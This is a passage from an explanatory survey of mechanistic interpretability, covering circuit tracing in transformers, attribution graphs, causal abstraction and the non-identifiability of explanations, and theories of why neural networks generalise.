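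Finding a circuit took a great deal of manual work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search with a program called ACDC. It goes through the edges from the output backwards and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) explains. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that standard search programs average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit. This method assumes, without a test, that the model handles every example the same way. If the model used one route for short sentences and another for long ones, the circuit could mix the two.

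### Addition on a circle

The clearest success came with a much smaller network, the one that learned to add by turning numbers into rotations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 120 − 113 = 7. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

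It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 113 means completing a full turn, which changes nothing. The attention heads and neurons combine the two numbers using the angle-addition identities:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
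```

The output weights then score every possible answer c:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

With a single value of k, the right answer barely wins. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 turns the angle by 14 × 8 = 112 steps out of 113, almost a full turn, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five values of k and adds up the results. Here are the scores if all five count equally:

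| k | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues first suspected something like this because the weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves. They tested it by ablation. Replacing 433 of the neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five waves from the output raised the loss a lot. Removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions worse. Finally, they removed the five sines and five cosines from the neurons' activations, and the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

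The circuit also helped explain why the network got its training pairs right early on but failed on new ones for thousands of passes through the data before suddenly improving. When Nanda and colleagues measured the five waves separately, they found that the circuit had been growing gradually long before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that other networks learned modular addition with a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from this one, the "clock". A single network can also run several algorithms in parallel.

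### Attribution graphs

Sines and cosines were enough for Nanda's group to describe fully how a network performed one task. No comparable set of terms exists for a commercial language model, so Anthropic's researchers had to learn one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's layers of neurons with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. For the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest dictionary had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

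The replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the attention weights from the original. The result matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

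An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With the attention weights fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, so the edges are easy to define:

edge from s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ
input to t = Σₛ aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s and wₛₜ is the weight that connects it to feature t. Suppose features for "Dallas" and "state" have activations of 4 and 2, and weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to a feature for Texas. The edges are 2 and 0.6, so the Texas feature receives 2.6. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A program typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which leaves a graph that explains a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining nodes and group similar features by hand.

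*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the method to examine how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the answer, Austin, normally takes two steps, but the model could have memorised a link between the two cities. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Other edges run directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

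The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The changed answer is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the method of intervening does not guarantee that the answer will match the graph. Effects on other features can be weaker evidence, because the method guarantees that some of them will match.

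Haiku's arithmetic looks different from addition on a circle. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that computes the last digit from 6 + 9, which together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the explanation is incomplete.

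Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mainly successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The most serious omission is attention. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

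Error nodes leave another gap, because the graph doesn't explain where their values come from. Haiku refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be just as important as active ones. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. Explaining why Haiku made up an answer requires explaining why those features were off.

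A graph may also describe the replacement model correctly but the original model incorrectly. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Networks trained to be traced

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided a replacement model by training networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every update, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each edge in their circuits is a single weight.

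"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares circuits in transformers whose weights are mostly zero with circuits in ordinary transformers. It uses 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse transformer were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well.

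One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive for both single and double marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

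Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It counts opening brackets by averaging a signal for them over all the tokens so far. If each bracket adds 1 to the total, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is better evidence than an ablation on the original task, because it concerned inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit.

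A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, and at a given size, removing more weights makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that such models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They are also trying to explain ordinary models by training them together with sparse ones, using "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, changing the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translating that change made the ordinary model much more likely to write the wrong mark. The effect was smaller in a second test on a different task.

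*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by one of the OpenAI researchers, compares these results with the GPT-2 name circuit. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity in the OpenAI models. The researcher concedes that the comparison is not straightforward, because OpenAI built new models to be interpretable and Wang's group explained an existing one.

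### Large models, narrow behaviour

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models trained on code and simple stories can be explained one by one. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) attempts to extract circuits from models more than ten times the size of Pythia-70m.

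The size of the model is a poor guide to how much a circuit explains, because some circuits cover far more behaviour than others:

| Circuit | Model | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | One layer, 512 neurons | All 12,769 possible inputs |
| Names | GPT-2 small | Sentences from 15 templates |
| Quotation marks | Small weight-sparse transformer | One choice between two tokens |
| Dallas | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt |

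*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still gives the GPT-2 name circuit as the standard for tracing by hand. It adds that larger models often carry out an algorithm redundantly or spread it over many parts, which makes a single path harder to find. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone could fully understand such a model, because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. That seems right about whole models, but it doesn't rule out tracing one behaviour at a time.

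### From effects to a diagram

Ablating parts one at a time isn't enough to show how they fit together. Suppose ablating either part A or part B lowers the output from 1 to 0. A might pass its value to B, which passes it to the output, or A and B might work separately and the output be their product. To find out, one can ablate A and restore B's normal activation. The output returns to 1 in the first network but stays at 0 in the second. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), circuits have the advantage of showing how parts combine, which a ranking of parts can miss, but the results are sensitive to the set-up and the contrasting inputs.

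A diagram can also suggest an unexpected explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found planned words in about half the poems they examined.

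People still have to choose the behaviour and the prompts, name the features and decide which ones belong together. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed an hour or two to understand a graph when the method worked, and longer to test it. Gao's group spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted. Names are easy to get wrong. Ameisen and colleagues judged one feature by example texts alone and thought it was for sums ending in 5, when it was for adding 6 and 9. They could correct this because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a mistake about a refusal feature would be much harder to catch.

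AI may take over some of this work, and *ADAG* (2026) attempts to describe attribution graphs automatically. But a model that has read about a famous circuit can describe it without tracing anything, so tests of whether AI can find circuits need to use unpublished ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 name circuit, including its main types of attention head, and refers to published work on the circuit, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

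## How can an explanation of a network's inner workings be shown to be right?

Researchers who trace circuits test them by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. A successful test supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others that would have passed the same test. Theorists have therefore tried to define exactly when an algorithm explains a network. They have found that many incompatible algorithms can meet the usual criteria for explaining the same network.

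### Swapping a sum between two runs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simple algorithm is a true account of a network. It matches each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the matching part. This relation is called causal abstraction.

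Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. One algorithm for this adds x and y first:

```
S = x + y
output = S + z
```

Suppose we think a group of neurons holds S. We run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the activations of those neurons, and substitute them for the same neurons' activations in a run on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. This is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict the result. If the prediction is right for every pair of inputs, the neurons play the role of S. Their activations may also be correlated with z, but the network doesn't use them to carry z to the output.

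A single swap can be poor evidence. A network that added y and z first, or x and z, would also output 12 here, because 4, 5 and 6 are each three more than 1, 2 and 3. Taking the sum from a run on (4, 6, 9) separates the three algorithms:

| Sum that the neurons hold | Output on (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 15 + 1 = 16 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Since a variable may correspond to a direction rather than a neuron, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap.

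The 2021 paper applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT answered 88% of a difficult test correctly, and its internal states partly matched an algorithm from formal logic. An older kind of network answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

Partial matches are common even in arithmetic. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then tested several algorithms as explanations of each layer. Up to layer 4 the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted every swap. The sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because the model processes text from left to right and can't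 use the third number while it is processing the second.

One hypothesis, that the swapped part holds x + y + z, fitted perfectly at every layer. But it explains almost nothing, because it is true of any part that carries everything the output depends on. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report how many inputs an explanation covers as well as how accurate it is. They got better results by using different algorithms for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained.

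### 45,543 readings of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests single out one explanation, a property known as identifiability. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the value of every gate followed from the gates before it. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searching for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total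 of 159 ways, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

A neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate, because its activation is a number while a gate is only on or off. In the hand-made exclusive-or network, neuron h1 has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four inputs. It is an OR gate if "on" means above 0.5, and an AND gate if "on" means above 1.5. The AND interpretation fails because h2 is also an AND gate, and exclusive-or can't be computed from two copies of AND. In networks with more neurons, more interpretations remain possible.

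The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

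These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits may differ only by a part that does nothing. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a network that has two internal neurons:

```
A = X
B = X
Y = A or B
```

The output is right with either neuron deleted, so A alone and B alone are equally good circuits, and equally small. But if we force A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1, which someone who thought only B mattered would not expect. Only the circuit with both neurons gives the right output under all such changes. A better intervention leaves one explanation here, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

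### A mapping that does the work itself

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the rule can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that performs the task.

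The theorem has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must lead to different activations in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some setting of its activations that produces it. The network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps. Finally, it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks roughly meet these conditions.

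The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated rule can therefore act as a lookup table. For each swap, it supplies activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, regardless of how the network solves the task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that such rules can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm chooses the answer based on the order of the two names. With an eight-layer network as the translation rule, they got nearly perfect accuracy on swaps at every stage of the model's training, including before training began. The model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The method also worked on models too small ever to learn the task.

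The usual way to avoid this is to assume that the network represents the algorithm's variables linearly, as directions, and to allow only rotations. With rotations, accuracy in the same experiment rose roughly in line with the model's ability and was close to perfect only at the end of training. One argument for the assumption is that each neuron takes a weighted sum of earlier activations, so it can use, in a single step, information stored along a direction. But this doesn't show that a given variable is stored that way. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linearity, but that they can't justify this formally.

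Testing the rule on new examples also helps to check an explanation. When the researchers learned a complicated rule from one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect rule exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the rule they learn will work on new inputs.

Even rotations can mislead. Consider another network that adds three numbers:

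```
p = x + y + z
q = x + y − z
output = p
```

This network adds all three numbers at once, in p, and never uses q. But (p + q)/2 equals x + y, and (p − q)/2 equals z. In a run on (1, 2, 3), we can replace the value of (p + q)/2 with the 10 from a run on (4, 6, 9). Then p becomes 10 + 3 = 13, as if the network had added x and y first and then z. The swap succeeds only because the unused q contains the information needed to separate z from the total. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described related illusions in language models in 2023.

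### Comparing with an untrained network

Whatever a method finds in a network with random weights, the network can't have learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends applying the same method to many randomised copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

B is the number of copies. If there are 20 copies and none matches the trained network, p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

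The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a layer's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but not significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. A successful probe therefore doesn't establish that the network computed what the probe found.

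Comparing trained layers with random ones can also confirm that a network has learned something. In the language model Pythia, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's starting representations of the words accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

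In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, training them on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described the items in each dictionary, then used its descriptions to judge where the items were active. For the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well on the random copies as on the trained models. The descriptions were nearly useless only when the network received fresh random numbers for each occurrence of a token. Giving a token the same numbers every time was apparently enough to produce items that a model could describe.

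The scores did not reflect a difference between the items in the random copies and those in the trained models. Most items in the random copies responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained models, items in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Autoencoders may therefore find learned features in trained models, but a good description score isn't evidence that they have.

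Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In some versions they kept the dictionary's directions at or near random values, and in another they fixed the weights that determine when each item is active.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
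| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because one version of the autoencoder could still learn a lot. It let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a direction that has turned that far can have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

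Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They built the activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions appearing much more often than others. Each autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

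### Circuits that change with the sample

A circuit found in a trained model may also depend on which prompts the researchers used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on three language tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit. They scored the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of ten edges with five in common score 5/15, or one third.

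The circuits varied widely when the researchers resampled the prompts, reworded them, or changed technical choices such as taking a median instead of a mean. The fast approximations that most search programs use added noise, but the effect of a single edge differed greatly between sentences even when calculated exactly.

Some of that variation may be real, since a model may use different routes for different sentences, and more data won't remove it. Méloux and his co-authors recommend routinely repeating a search on resampled data and reporting how stable the circuit is.

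### How hard is it to find the smallest explanation?

An explanation with a mathematical guarantee would avoid the uncertainty of sampling, but finding one can take impossibly long. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study two kinds. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that settles the decision whatever values the other inputs have. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that could change the decision if they had different values. For the loan applicant with a low income and an unpaid debt, the smallest reasons are:

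| The bank rejects people with | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Either problem | One of the problems | Both problems |
| Both problems only | Both problems | One of the problems |

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy with two inputs, but in general it is NP-hard even for a decision tree, which means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. It is harder still for neural networks, because even checking a proposed reason may involve trying an enormous number of values for the other inputs. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is easy for a decision tree but NP-hard for a network.

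Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2024 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable too, though some less ambitious versions are feasible.

These are worst-case results, typically proved using networks built to encode a difficult logical puzzle, and the networks people train may be easier to explain. Researchers may also accept an explanation that isn't the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that this makes the problem much easier when the aim is to explain a model's average behaviour over a fixed dataset. In that case, adding an input to the set never lowers the average probability that the set settles the decision, so a program can start with all the inputs and try leaving out each one in turn. With 1,000 inputs it needs only 1,000 checks, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. It ends with a set from which it can't remove anything, though a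 smaller set may exist. This method fails for single decisions, such as a rejected loan application, because adding an input can lower the probability, and the problem remains NP-hard.

### What a claim should state

Two papers from 2026 try to stop researchers from claiming more than they have tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every claim to specify the quantity being measured, the interventions it covers, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They distinguish three levels of evidence, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests:

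| Finding | Justified conclusion | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change works under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

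The data also limits which concepts an analysis can separate. If all the positive reviews in a collection are about films and all the negative ones are about restaurants, no analysis of that collection can distinguish a feature that responds to praise from one that responds to films.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to argue that researchers should consider how far a result depends on how it was measured, and treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. Researchers should then establish whether the network uses the information they have found, what each part does with it, and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check which findings hold in other conditions and networks, and the results may lead them to revise their choice of parts.

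An intervention can change behaviour without showing what the altered part does. Silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops them singing immediately, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions. Ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 was misleading too, because other heads took over their function. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to predict before an intervention which later activations should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same.

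Their last step may also make uniqueness less of a problem. They cite evidence that a model can keep using much the same algorithm during training while the parts that carry it out change. A claim about the algorithm could then be right even if no claim about particular neurons stays true for long.

### Is it enough for an explanation to work?

Many researchers would reply that an explanation needn't be unique. If it lets people predict and control what a network does, it is no worse because another explanation does so equally well. Méloux and colleagues, who found the 85 circuits, take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues responded similarly to Makelov's illusions in 2024, arguing among other things that the explanations found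 by distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate a model's behaviour.

Appealing to usefulness is a good reply when the rival explanations agree about everything people intend to do with the network. Someone who only wants the answers to exclusive-or has no reason to choose among the 85 circuits, since they all give the same answers. A claim of usefulness also needs a control, because a method for steering a model may seem to work even when a random direction has the same effect.

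The reply is weaker when rival explanations lead to different actions. In the network where A and B both copy the input, an engineer who thinks only A matters might try to disable the behaviour by deleting A. Nothing would change, and in such a small network the engineer would notice at once. In a large language model, the second route might operate only on rare inputs. The deletion would then seem to work in every test that didn't include those inputs, and the behaviour would return when someone used one.

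## What does mathematics explain about how networks learn?

The training of a network follows an explicit rule, even though it may be hard to choose between explanations of the finished network. Theorists study this rule to find out what a network learns first and why a network that fits its training examples also works on new ones, an ability they call generalisation.

### Networks that memorise noise

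Classical theory explained generalisation by limits on what a model can fit. A straight line can't pass through 100 scattered points, so if it comes close to all of them, the pattern is probably real. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether such limits explain generalisation in deep networks. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings.

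| Network | Weights | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. Memorising took only a little longer than learning the true labels. The networks could also memorise labels for pictures of pure static, and a larger network memorised 95% of more than a million random ImageNet labels.

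*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks could not have reached a low training error on random labels if they could fit only simple patterns. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, in effect measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. It gives a useful limit on the test error only when it is low. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the limit is useless.

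Regularisation techniques, which discourage complicated solutions, don't solve the puzzle either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off random cropping and the penalty on large weights, the small Inception network's accuracy on new images fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but random guessing would give 0.1%.

### When adding weights helps again

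Textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, because a model that is too small misses real patterns and one that is too large fits noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that the error can peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is only just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then fall again, often below the bottom of the U. They called this double descent.

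For example, suppose the true rule is y = x and the training examples are (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.2), the second of which is slightly wrong. For x = 5, the right answer is 5.

| Model | Weights | Fit to the examples | Prediction for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = wx | 1 | Close | 5.2 |
| y = wx + b | 2 | Exact | 9 |
| The same, with two extra inputs | 4 | Exact | 4.4 |

With two weights, only one line fits both points, and the small error doubles its slope. The last model has two more inputs, each equal to 0.1 for one of the training examples and 0 everywhere else. Infinitely many settings of its four weights fit the points exactly, and the table uses the one with the smallest norm. In that solution, the extra weights fit most of the error, so the slope is 0.83 instead of 2.

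For a linear model, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds this smallest-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the norm. Belkin and colleagues saw the same thing in larger models that combined fixed random features of handwritten digits. With 10,000 training examples, the norm and the error both peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier, and both fell as more features were added. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, had its peak at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden neurons.

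Double descent made the puzzle harder because we can't even tell from the number of weights whether adding more will help or hurt. A small norm doesn't fully explain why a model does well on new data, either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of digits before fitting a model, the norm rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved.

The peak is also easy to avoid. It is clearest when some training labels are wrong. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it using networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training practices remove it.

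### Is deep learning so mysterious?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had the tools to explain both results all along. Linear models can produce them too, and physicists described double descent in 1989. What matters, he says, is not which functions a model could fit but which ones it prefers among those that fit. An old theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

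true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and P is the probability that someone assigned to the learned function before seeing the data. If simpler functions get higher probabilities, a function that compresses to C bits has a P of roughly 2⁻ᶜ.

With 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, a trained network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels can't be. The formula then gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. So the theorem distinguishes the two cases that Rademacher complexity could not. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type in 2022 to guarantee an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions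 of weights.

Wilson is right that generalisation no longer looks paradoxical. But the theorem applies only after someone has trained the network and found that it compresses well. It doesn't explain why training produces such a network, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. He doubts that gradient descent is essential, citing an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted its examples, and found that it generalised competitively. Guessing is feasible only for very small problems, however, and it can't show the order in which a network learns.

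### Strong patterns first

The simplest network in which that order appears has two weights, v and w, one after the other. It multiplies its input by both, so only their product a = vw matters, and training should bring a to a target s. With the loss ½(s − a)² and very small steps, gradient descent becomes

dv/dt = w(s − a)
dw/dt = v(s − a)

The product therefore changes at the rate (v² + w²)(s − a). If the weights start equal they stay equal, so v² + w² = 2a and

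da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows down again near the target. Starting from a₀, the product reaches half the target at

t = ln[(s − a₀)/a₀] / 2s

Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the pattern with s = 3 is half learned after 1.33 units of time, and the pattern with s = 1 after 3.45. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its target. With a single weight in place of two, da/dt = s − a and both patterns would be half learned at about 0.69, so the order comes from having more than one layer.

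*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that the same equation governs much larger deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLU or other nonlinear function. The correlations between inputs and outputs split into independent patterns, called singular modes, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each mode follows the two-weight equation separately.

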